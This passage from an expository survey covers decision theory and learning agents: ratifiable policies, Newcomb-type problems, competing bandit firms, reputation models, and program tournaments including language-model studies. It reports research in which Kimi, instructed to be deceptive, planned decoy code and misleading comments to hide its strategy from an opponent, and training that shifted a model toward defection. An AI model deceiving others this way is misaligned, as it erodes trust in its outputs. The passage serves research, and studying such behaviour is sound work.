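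A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is best when the agent is known to follow that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable in this version of the problem, because an agent known to one-box would get 15 by two-boxing and 10 by one-boxing. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent known to two-box gets 5 by two-boxing and would get nothing by one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on a policy that wasn't ratifiable, some other action would be better given that policy. The learner would eventually discover this by trying that action, and it would switch. The theorem covers several standard learning methods, provided that the learner never stops exploring, although it may explore more and more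 rarely.

A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing indefinitely, because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn more. Continued exploration, even if rare, eventually leads the learner to two-box. A predictor who understands how the learner works can foresee this, so the learner's promise to one-box would not be credible.

When a learner plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier (3, 2, 0 and −1), if both copies cooperate with probability p, cooperating yields 3p − 1, defecting yields 3p, and the policy is worth 2p. Defecting always yields more than cooperating, so only full defection is ratifiable, even though full cooperation is the best policy.

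Ratifiable policies can be good, but there may be several, and a learner can settle on a poor one. Suppose two copies of an agent each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, because a copy that switched alone would get nothing.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. An agent known as a one-boxer for one long period and as a two-boxer for another would average 10 in the first and 5 in the second. Each period would have to last long enough for observers to notice the change and respond. A car manufacturer could do this by changing the driving style of all its cars in a city and waiting for local drivers to adjust.

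In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies and tested it on a Newcomb's problem with 1 point in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. With 5 points in the transparent box, the threshold would be 0.75. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent can choose well if it judges policies, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn their value by trial.

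### Learners that never settle

Sometimes a learner can't settle on any policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and outcomes change smoothly with the agent's policy, but a learner may not reach it.

One example is a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows his policy and goes to each city with the same probability as he does. The man gets 10 points if he avoids Death and nothing otherwise. His best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which gives him 5 points on average.

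Many learners take the action that looks best and explore only occasionally, so they never choose evenly between the two cities. If such a learner goes to Damascus 90 percent of the time, it gets 1 on average there and 9 in Aleppo. It therefore comes to prefer Aleppo, Death follows, and Damascus starts to look better again. Whichever city it favours, the learner averages only 1.8. It may still visit each city half the time in the long run, so someone who counted its visits might think it was tossing a coin. Death can predict the learner much better than that person could, because Death knows which city the learner currently favours.

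Other learners choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and gradually favour the actions with higher estimates more strongly. They can learn to randomise. In one variant, the man still gets 5 points if he meets Death in Aleppo, and the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. In simulations, these learners reliably found this policy if the shift was slow enough.

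Even these learners fail in some problems. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and a learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners kept switching between actions, and those that mostly took the best-looking action switched in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner settles in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

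### Experiments that never happen

Prediction can also prevent an agent from ever carrying out an experiment, a problem known as stuck exploration. Suppose the stranded traveller makes the same desert journey again and again, and he survives being left behind, losing only the ride. As before, the ride is worth 1,000 to him and the fare is 100. He has always paid, but decides to refuse the next time he reaches the city, to see what happens. The driver, a perfect predictor, foresees this and leaves him in the desert. Because he hasn't reached the city, his plan still stands for the next trip, and the driver leaves him behind again.

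The traveller loses 900 on every trip and never finds out what would have happened if he had refused to pay. If the driver instead mistook him for a payer 1 percent of the time, he would miss an average of 99 rides before he could try refusing. He would lose 89,100 from the missed rides, after fares, while the experiment would save him 100.

He can avoid getting stuck by tying the experiment to the date. If he plans to refuse only on the first of each month, he misses one ride a month and otherwise carries on as before. But he still never refuses in the city, because the driver leaves him behind on those days. To learn from this, he has to consider that his plans may affect whether the driver stops. A learner that compares only its actions in the city can't learn about refusing, because it has always paid there.

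### Exploring in the open

If an agent learns the wrong lesson from unpredictable trials, it could try exploring predictably, an idea Abram Demski considers in *Predictable Exploration*. He points out that an agent exploring at random learns only what happens when it takes an action nobody expected. If it chose its trials by a method others could predict, it would learn what happens when they expect the action.

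Predictable exploration works well in Newcomb's problem. The agent gets 10 on days when the predictor can see that it will one-box and 5 on days when the predictor can see that it will two-box, so one-boxing now does better in the trials. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, an opponent who can see that the agent will cooperate today has no reason to cooperate too. The agent gets −1 from cooperating predictably and 0 from defecting predictably, so it learns to defect. Predictable trials of single actions would not help in Damascus either, because Death would be waiting in whichever city the agent tried, and the agent would never discover that tossing a coin is better.

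Demski therefore suggests exploring policies that respond to the other player. His example is NicerBot, which estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose it adds 5 percentage points, and Ben can see that he is facing it. With the usual payoffs, always defecting would bring Ben 0.15 on average. Cooperating 95 percent of the time would bring him 2.05, the most he can get, and the agent 1.85. If Ben did this, the agent would learn that NicerBot gets good results and would adopt the policy outside its experiments too. When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate slightly more than the other until both always cooperate.

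Demski admits several flaws in this plan. Some opponents will defect against NicerBot anyway, including agents that follow certain versions of causal and evidential decision theory. A shrewder opponent may defect because it realises that its responses teach the agent which policies to use. For example, Ben could defect whenever the agent tries NicerBot, so that NicerBot earns the agent −0.05. When the agent tries a policy of always cooperating, Ben could cooperate just often enough for the agent to gain a little. The agent would then learn to accept a very unequal arrangement, like the one Ann's program accepted earlier.

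Another difficulty is that the agent may be able to predict its own trials. If it is already sure that it will one-box today, it can't reliably estimate what two-boxing would lead to. Demski's answer uses a logical inductor, a reasoning system that works like a betting market and improves its estimates of mathematical claims the longer it runs. The agent runs the market briefly, chooses a policy, and then runs the market for longer to get the information that the policy needs. Other players who compute for longer can predict which policy the agent will explore, even though the early market can't.

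The drawback is that the market's estimates are poor when it has run only briefly. The agent needs to choose its policy early enough for others to predict it, but late enough to choose sensibly, and Demski says it is unclear what "sensible" should mean here. The full set of possible policies is also far too large for the market to evaluate. He thinks a small set based on a few key beliefs might be enough, but doesn't know how to select it.

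### A language model trained against its copies

Bell and colleagues studied only simple value-based learners and left open whether other methods behave the same way. Developers often train language models by sampling many answers to a question and making the better-scoring ones more likely. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported the results of training the model Kimi K2.6 this way on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself.

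The researchers wrote 32 short scenarios. In one, the model plays a stallholder at a fair who must choose between keeping the standard price and cutting it, and a copy of the model reading the same text plays the other stallholder. In most scenarios, each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each answer by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

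If 90 percent of the answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 on average and a defecting one scores 1.8, while the overall average is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely. With these payoffs, the average score equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls as training continues and reaches 0 if every answer defects.

One reader objected that training which lowers the average score has failed. Others replied that standard methods improve a model on the assumption that its opponents stay the same, and the trained model would do better than the original against a fixed opponent. But the model plays against copies of itself, which change along with it. The same argument implies that these methods would teach a model to two-box in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

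The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the training would also change Kimi's stated views on decision theory. When asked to name the correct theory, the trained model chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as the original, based on 1,000 samples. The researchers also used a benchmark of 130 questions on which causal and evidential decision theory can disagree. On 24 of them, Kimi's answer changed from one that only evidential theory supports to one that only causal theory supports, and on 2 it changed the other way.

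Whether Kimi expressed the new view depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, Kimi never answered that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, and after training it gave that answer in 18 of 20 samples. But the researchers also asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour cooperating in such cases, recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma. Kimi answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. This suggests that the training changed which arguments Kimi tends to produce without giving it a settled conviction.

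The study tested only one model, and the researchers designed the scenarios to produce the effect as easily as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such direct copies of the puzzle. In more ordinary tasks involving several models, the pressure towards causal reasoning could be much weaker, and other training might easily cancel it. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. A developer of the benchmark saw such results as a sign that AI companies don't yet do much training of the relevant kind.

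A related experiment suggests that such training may affect more than decision theory. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as dividing money with someone else. Kimi's training may likewise have encouraged self-interested answers in general, some of which happen to match causal decision theory.

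Developers could avoid the pull towards defection by rewarding copies for their combined score. With the payoffs above, the pair gets 2 points in total if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Cooperating adds 1 point to the reward whatever the other copy does, so training would favour cooperation.

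## Competing firms that experiment on their customers

In Newcomb's problem, a learner lost points because the predictor knew that it explored. Experiments can harm a firm more directly, because some customers get worse service while the firm learns, and those who notice can go elsewhere.

Suppose a phone repair shop has a method that works 60 percent of the time. A new method has a 0.3 probability of working 90 percent of the time and a 0.7 probability of working only 20 percent of the time, so its success rate averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Suppose ten trials are enough to tell which rate is the true one. The shop loses an average of 10 × (0.6 − 0.41) = 1.9 successful repairs during the trials. Afterwards it switches if the new method is better, which adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09 successes per customer on average. The trials are therefore worthwhile only if about 22 or more customers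 remain after them.

Suppose a rival always uses the old method. If customers know both shops' plans, they expect a 41 percent chance of success at the experimenting shop during its trials and 60 percent at the rival, so they all choose the rival. The experimenting shop never gets the ten customers it needs, even though its success rate after the trials would average 69 percent.

Customers might instead judge by recent results. Suppose the shop manages to finish its trials and the results match the odds. With probability 0.3, it has nine successes out of ten and wins the market. Otherwise, it has two out of ten and loses all its customers, and its score stays there because no customers return to change it. Its expected market share is 30 percent, compared with 50 percent if it had kept to the old method.

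### Customers who know the algorithm

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies both kinds of customer. The title refers to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. In the paper's model, two firms have the same set of options with unknown success rates. Customers arrive one at a time and choose a firm, which then chooses an option and sees whether it succeeds. Each firm commits to an algorithm before the first customer arrives and wants the largest possible market share. The firms charge nothing and compete on quality, as free search engines do.

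The simplest algorithm, called greedy, always picks the option that looks best on the data so far. It never experiments on purpose, so it can get stuck with a poor option.

Customers of the first kind know both algorithms, the starting odds and how many people came before them, but no results. They choose the firm with the higher expected success rate. Suppose one firm is greedy, and the other behaves identically until its tenth customer, on whom it plans to experiment. Aridor and colleagues prove that everyone from the market's tenth customer onwards then chooses the greedy firm. The other firm has had at most nine customers by then, so it loses the market before it runs its first experiment. The greedy firm keeps learning from its customers, while its rival gets no new data to help it catch up. The only equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy.

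A few inattentive customers can change this. If one customer in ten picks a shop at random, the experimenting repair shop gets 5 percent of the market whatever its plan, so it completes its ten trials after about 200 customers have entered the market. Soon afterwards, customers who know the plan can expect a 69 percent success rate there, so they all switch to it. Aridor and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which an algorithm that learns sufficiently faster than its rival eventually wins every customer who isn't choosing at random.

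A firm can beat a rival that experiments on its customers by copying the rival's algorithm but occasionally giving a customer the option that currently looks best instead of experimenting. The firm may learn less from each customer, but its service is slightly better on average, so it attracts nearly everyone and ends up with more data. When firms can make such small changes, at least one of two competing firms may always want to switch algorithms.

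Firms can sustain exploration more easily if customers respond gradually to differences in quality. A firm then needs a smaller advantage in learning to win more than half of the market, though its lead may be slight. But if customers chose entirely at random, a better algorithm would bring no extra customers. Firms in this model therefore have the strongest reason to explore when competition is moderate.

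### Customers who see only a score

Customers of the second kind know nothing about the algorithms. They see each firm's reputation score, the average result of its last 100 customers, and choose the firm with the higher score. Aridor and colleagues simulated this case because it was too complicated to solve mathematically.

Each simulated market had ten options and usually 2,000 customers. Both firms first served some customers without competition, which gave each a starting score. Each firm could use the greedy algorithm, Thompson sampling, or an algorithm that tries a random option 5 percent of the time. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. It explores widely at first and less as it learns, and without competition it does best of the three in the long run.

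The simulations covered three types of market, with 1,000 examples of each. In the first, many options are very good or very bad. In the second, success rates are spread evenly between 25 and 75 percent. In the third, one option succeeds 70 percent of the time and the rest 50 percent. The table shows the average market share of a firm using Thompson sampling when it competes with a greedy one.

| Type of market | 20 starting customers | 250 starting customers | 500 starting customers |
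|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good or bad options | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Evenly spread | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One option better than the rest | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With only 20 starting customers, exploration loses in the first two types of market because it leads to worse results early on, when customers are already comparing scores. With more starting customers, the firm can do much of its exploring before it has to compete. The third type has no very bad options to try, which may be why exploration wins there from the start.

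An early disadvantage can become permanent. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a "death spiral" in which a firm loses customers, so it learns more slowly and loses still more. In the first type of market with 20 starting customers, the last customer to choose a different firm from the customer before was, on average, the 68th of 2,000. In at least half of these markets, every customer chose the same firm.

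A better average score doesn't guarantee a larger market share either. In the first type of market, the algorithm that explores 5 percent of the time had a higher average score than the greedy algorithm, but the greedy one won 56 percent of customers, even with 500 starting customers. Suppose, for example, that a greedy firm scores 0.72 in six markets out of ten, where it has found the best option, and 0.50 in the other four, where it is stuck. A rival that scores 0.70 everywhere has the better average but loses six markets by a small margin.

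Customers who choose a firm at random help here too, but slowly. When one customer in ten ignored the scores and chose this way, Thompson sampling's share in the first type of market rose from 43 percent after 2,000 customers to 76 percent after 10,000. Without such customers, it stayed at about 30 percent.

### What a first mover gains

A firm that enters the market first can explore while its customers have no other firm to choose. The next table shows its average market share after a greedy rival enters, again in markets with many very good or very bad options.

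| First mover's algorithm | Rival arrives 50 customers later | 200 later | 500 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Explores 5 percent of the time | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| Thompson sampling | 61% | 88% | 91% |

A head start of 50 customers was too short for Thompson sampling to benefit the first mover. With a long enough head start, Thompson sampling was the first mover's best choice in all three types of market, whatever its rival did. The late entrant's best choice was still the greedy algorithm, except in markets with one better option.

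The first mover has both more data and an established score. Aridor and colleagues measured these advantages separately for a first mover with a head start of 200 customers. Using Thompson sampling, it got 85 percent of the market if it kept its data but the early results didn't count towards its score, and 66 percent if it kept its score but its algorithm lost the data. If both firms had entered together with 20 starting customers, it would have got 31 percent.

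Customers as a group were better off when one firm entered first than when both entered together, because one firm had explored. Adding more greedy firms did not help customers and, if anything, made average results slightly worse. But the first mover's data made it very hard for a newcomer to compete.

### Managers whose investments are watched

Customers want good service, so they avoid a firm whose experiments fail. An employer or investor may care more about whether a manager can tell good projects from bad ones. Holmstrom (1999) argued that a manager's concern for his career can make him want different risks from those that suit the firm. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) shows that this concern can make him invest too early or too late.

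In her model, an able manager gradually learns whether a project is good, while a less able one learns nothing. Each manager knows his own type, but the market doesn't. It sees when he invests and eventually finds out whether the project was good. The manager cares about profit and reputation, and cannot undo an investment.

Suppose there is only one chance to invest, and the project is equally likely to earn 1 or lose 9. A manager interested only in profit would invest if he were at least 90 percent sure that the project would succeed. An uninformed manager would expect to lose 4 by investing, which is more than a better reputation is worth to him. So only a well-informed manager invests, and the market concludes that he is able even if the project fails. If that conclusion is worth 0.5 to him on average, he invests when he is only 85 percent sure.

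Now suppose the project either earns 3 or loses 1. An uninformed manager expects to gain 1 and invests straight away, so holding back is a sign of ability. If looking able is again worth 0.5, an able manager invests only when he is at least 37.5 percent sure of success, although 25 percent would be enough if he cared only about profit. He therefore turns down a project with a one-in-three chance of success, even though it would earn 1/3 on average.

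When there are several chances to invest, reputation makes the able manager invest too early if the possible loss is large enough, and too late if the project looks profitable from the start. In each case he shows his ability by doing something an uninformed manager would expect to lose by copying. Shahanaghi points out that he is therefore encouraged to rush when haste is most dangerous and to wait when acting early would be best. Her results assume that the market learns how good the project was even if nobody invests in it, and that the manager cares only about his final reputation.

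Concern for reputation can also keep a failing project going. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer (2020) give the example of bankers who may roll over bad loans because admitting failure would hurt their standing.

An adviser may prevent a test of her own judgment. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who warns engineers that a project needs unusually intensive work. If they use the standard method anyway, the result shows whether she was right. In one equilibrium, she allows this test once, and after it improves her reputation, she withholds the next project. The incoming engineers then never see the standard method used, so they find it more expensive to try. When she offers projects again, they choose the intensive method, which always succeeds and reveals little about her warnings. If her ability is low, occasional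 outside reviews eventually end this protection, but that can take a long time.

### Credit for honest trials

The customers in *Competing Bandits* think only about their next visit. Someone who expected to return many times might accept a trial now for better service later. A firm that set prices could also compensate customers for taking part in trials. The repair shop, for example, could give each trial customer a discount worth 0.19 of a successful repair. Aridor and colleagues suggest that prices might prevent death spirals, but they do not model prices. They also assume that the quality of each option never changes, so a firm that has found the best one has no reason to keep exploring.

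These customers also give a firm no credit for experimenting honestly, since they score a failed trial the same as careless work. Research on expert reputation suggests what such credit might change. Suppose competent experts succeed at risky projects 80 percent of the time and others 40 percent, and that people are 90 percent sure an expert is competent. A success raises this belief to about 95 percent, but a failure lowers it to 75 percent. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) argues that experts recommend fewer risks as their reputation grows, because failures then reveal more than successes.

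However, this expert fails only 24 percent of the time, so the average belief afterwards is still 90 percent. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov 2025) shows that career concerns alone then make the expert cautious only if a loss of reputation matters more to the expert than an equal gain. The result assumes that successes and failures are equally visible and that safe work reveals nothing about ability.

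The expert has more reason to be cautious if failed work goes unrecognised. Suppose half of all failures do, and bring no career benefit. If career value is proportional to reputation, a risky project is then worth 0.81 on average and a safe one 0.90. Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which they accept a study before anyone knows its results, so failures stay on the record and count towards a researcher's reputation. Lukyanov predicts that this will lead respected researchers to take more risks, and that a smaller share of risky studies will succeed.

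Customers could give a firm similar credit only if they could recognise an honest trial. Otherwise a careless firm could call its failures experiments, just as a central bank can claim an emergency when there isn't one.

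## Tournaments between visible programs and written strategies

Theorists designed programs such as FairBot to show that cooperation is possible, but people who want to win a contest may write quite different programs. In 2013 users of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code, with a prize of half a bitcoin.

Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme. It received its opponent's source code, had ten seconds to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect), and played every other entry once. Two programs that defected against each other got 1 point each. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

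### Why random programs came first

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the forum post that announced the outcome, lists 21 entries. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80 percent of the time.

Many programs tried to predict an opponent by running its code and watching what it did. A random program may cooperate in such a trial run and then defect in the match, so it sometimes exploited opponents that would have recognised a program that always defected.

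Luck also affected the scores, because each pair met only once. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader of the post ran the tournament another 100 times, these three averaged about 26 each, and the random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place.

The new leaders averaged 37 and 36 points and defected against nearly everyone. One cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against all others it waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any opponent trying to simulate it might run out of time and get 0 points instead of 1. The delay didn't raise its own score but held down its rivals' scores. That helps in a tournament with a single winner, but not in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where players care only about their own payoffs.

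The other leading program was meant to cooperate. It copied what its opponent would do, but only after checking that the opponent was seriously simulating it in turn. Its author had expected many opponents to pass this check, but in the official tournament none did, and the program defected in every match.

Other entries failed to analyze their opponents correctly. One searched its opponent's code for certain words. It cooperated with the persistent defector just described because that code contained the word "quine" (a program that reproduces its own text), and it would have cooperated with a plain defector because that code contained none of the words. Another crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code.

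Public statements were also unreliable. Before the deadline, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but the program they submitted defected against exactly those opponents.

Entrants also misjudged which programs they would face. One person submitted an unconditional cooperator after it did well in tests against strategies discussed on the forum. The actual entries defected much more than those strategies, and nearly a fifth of them played at random.

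### Simulation as a built-in tool

A second contest, in 2014, gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes this as a response to the failures of 2013. Matches now lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none.

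Since everyone knew which round was the last, the backward induction that undermined the chain store's threat applied here too. But a program that could simulate later rounds could punish a defection before it happened. One participant described a program that cooperates until either player defects, and in round 98 simulates how its opponent will play the last two rounds. If the simulation shows a defection, the program defects from then on. An opponent that would defect at the end gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds, instead of the 9 it would get by cooperating.

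One programmer, whose entry shared first place, considered having it defect in the last round but decided against it because opponents could have predicted the defection. Many of the successful programs simulated an opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Some still hurt both themselves and their rivals. One program's defection in the third-last round lowered its own score by 2 points and its rival's by 5.

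### Language models that read and write programs

Programs in these contests could run each other's code but could hardly interpret it, whereas language models can do both to some extent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. A random guess would be right half the time.

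To find out whether the models relied on helpful names, the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. In a harder version, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the accuracy of four models that reasoned before answering:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
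| o4-mini | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75% | 75% | 66% |

Some models were much more accurate when they reasoned before answering. Mistral Small got 40 percent right on the original code when it answered at once and 80 percent when it reasoned first. The models were also less accurate on the 85 strategies that involve chance, which fits the success of random programs in 2013. Exploring at random makes an agent harder to predict from its code, and also harder to trust.

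An accuracy of 84 percent would be enough to deter defection in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma if mistakes were equally common in both directions. A reader would then catch 84 percent of defectors and wrongly suspect 16 percent of cooperators. The difference is 68 percentage points, and about 33 are needed to make defection unprofitable. But nobody wrote the library's strategies to fool a reader, and the models may have seen them, or discussions of them, in training.

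### Cooperative and deceptive authors

In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the model Kimi K2 each write a plan and turn it into code. The two programs then played each other, and each copy could study the other's last program and the results before writing a new one. Every match-up went through ten such cycles, and the researchers repeated each match-up ten times.

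One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the 2014 contest. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers gave each copy of the model one of three instructions. Some copies only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The rest could mislead the opponent whenever that helped.

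The cooperative authors mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied its logic. The deceptive authors tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints to any notable extent. All three types generally scored best against cooperative authors, but this hurt the cooperative authors only moderately. The deceptive authors did not do much better than their opponents.

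One deceptive author in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always chased coins by the same simple rule. It planned to test each of its own moves against that rule and choose the best, and to hide this with a decoy function that did nothing and comments claiming that the program used a slightly improved simple rule. But the program it wrote contains neither the decoy nor any comments, and the look-ahead is clearly visible in the main loop. The language model that classified the programs saw the plans as well as the code, so its count of feints may include some that the opponent never saw.

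The agents came to rely largely on their opponents' past behavior, even though the full code was available. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. By then, their authors had seen how the opponent behaved and could build their response into the next program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

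Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative authors was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a smaller test, paired copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that would cooperate with similar code. These programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after both had cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating only with identical code would have failed, because the two programs differed. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, so similarity may have contributed little to the cooperation.

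The study appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, but a single model, Kimi K2, wrote all the programs in the main experiment, which had only ten repetitions. Much of what looks like a general tendency could be specific to that model.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues independently developed a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). They express each agent's policy as ordinary code because an agent controlled by a neural network cannot usefully read another network's millions of parameters. A language model rewrites each agent's code in turn as the best response to the other's current code, using the resulting scores and tests of whether the program runs properly.

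Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several simple coordination games and a game in which players must coordinate their movements on a grid. Players in these games largely share interests, so success is weak evidence about whether the method would produce trust where betrayal is profitable. The paper is a technical report without peer review. Lin and colleagues decided not to submit this version to a conference because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had published the central idea first.

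### Strategies in plain language

In Glass's tournament, each strategy is a short document in English instead of a program. He argues that if an AI model is going to read a program and summarise what it does, the players might as well submit the summary. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads two documents at a time and decides how the first player would treat the second.

The game is a version of the dictator game from experimental economics. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all, and the recipient has no say. Extra units are worth less to someone who already has many, so Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v). Sharing is then worth 3.43 to each player, while keeping everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator and 0 to the recipient.

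Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about 5.07 times as much, compared with three times in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy in Glass's game can share with five others without a net loss if this leads one more to share with it.

Each of the nine strategies acts as dictator towards all nine, including a copy of itself. The table shows the results of these 81 decisions:

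| Strategy | Shares with a recipient that... | Number it shares with | Number that share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperates, but not with the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | follows a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
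| Anti-exploiter | seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | would share with copies of itself | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | responds to others in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | is anyone at all | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | (never shares) | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

In any single decision, taking earns the dictator 0.68 more than sharing. But when strategies were visible, Selfish, which always takes, did worst because only Generous shares with it. Generous, which always shares, came second to last because four of the nine strategies take from it.

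Six of the nine strategies, including both unconditional ones, are weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Only the top three are not dominated. Even so, a population of only Selfish is a Nash equilibrium, since no strategy can earn more than 4.11 against it.

### Punishing or protecting the generous

Generous causes a problem even when no selfish players are left. It then earns as much as other cooperators, so it can become more common by chance, which would give a new selfish player more victims. Cooperation coalition prevents this by taking from Generous and from other strategies it classifies as too lenient. Chivalry instead protects Generous players by taking from anyone who would take from them.

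Both strategies reward cooperation and punish selfishness, yet each takes from the other when they meet. Cooperation coalition classifies Chivalry as too generous, and Chivalry classifies Cooperation coalition as a bully. Together they score 5.5 points less than if they had shared. Glass suggests that first contact between two civilisations might fail in this way, with each side correctly seeing that the other has violated its moral code.

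Taking from generous strategies raises a strategy's score only if they outnumber their protectors by more than 5.07 to 1. Cooperation coalition faced a ratio of 5 to 1 and finished 0.05 points behind the winner, Mirror. It saved 3.38 points by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror did, but lost the 3.43 points that Chivalry would have shared with it.

Glass also modelled a population in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. He tried 2,000 random starting mixes under strong selection. In about 80 percent of them, the population ended up almost equally divided among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry survived and Generous made up about 17 percent. The two sides punish each other even though the total payoff differed by only 0.3 percent between the two outcomes.

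He then asked which strategy a group of altruists should submit if they care only about everyone's total payoff and all reason the same way. Cooperation coalition came first, and Mirror and Chivalry did almost as well. Generous came eighth, because its presence encourages self-interested players to submit strategies that exploit it.

### What the ranking depends on

The scores follow arithmetically from the 81 decisions, so only the choice of strategies and the decisions themselves are open to doubt. The nine strategies come from a larger collection of tournament entries and suggestions by AI models. Seven respond to the recipient and only one is plainly selfish, so the selection itself favours conditional cooperation.

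Small changes to the pool would change the winner. Adding a second copy of Generous would put Cooperation coalition 0.63 points ahead of Mirror, while adding a second copy of Chivalry instead would make Mirror win by 2.81. Glass acknowledges that such rankings hold only for a particular pool, because for any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it and treats it differently.

If every unit were worth the same to a player, the dictator would lose exactly what the recipient gained from sharing, and cooperation would bring no overall gain. For Chivalry to protect Generous, a share must be worth more than four times as much to the recipient as the dictator loses by giving it, which in this game requires an endowment above about 26 units.

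To check the decisions, Glass gave the same documents to two other language models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The models disagreed on five decisions, all of them borderline, such as whether a strategy was lenient enough for Cooperation coalition to punish. Safety filters stopped Fable 5 from answering in eight cases involving Chivalry, so an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided those.

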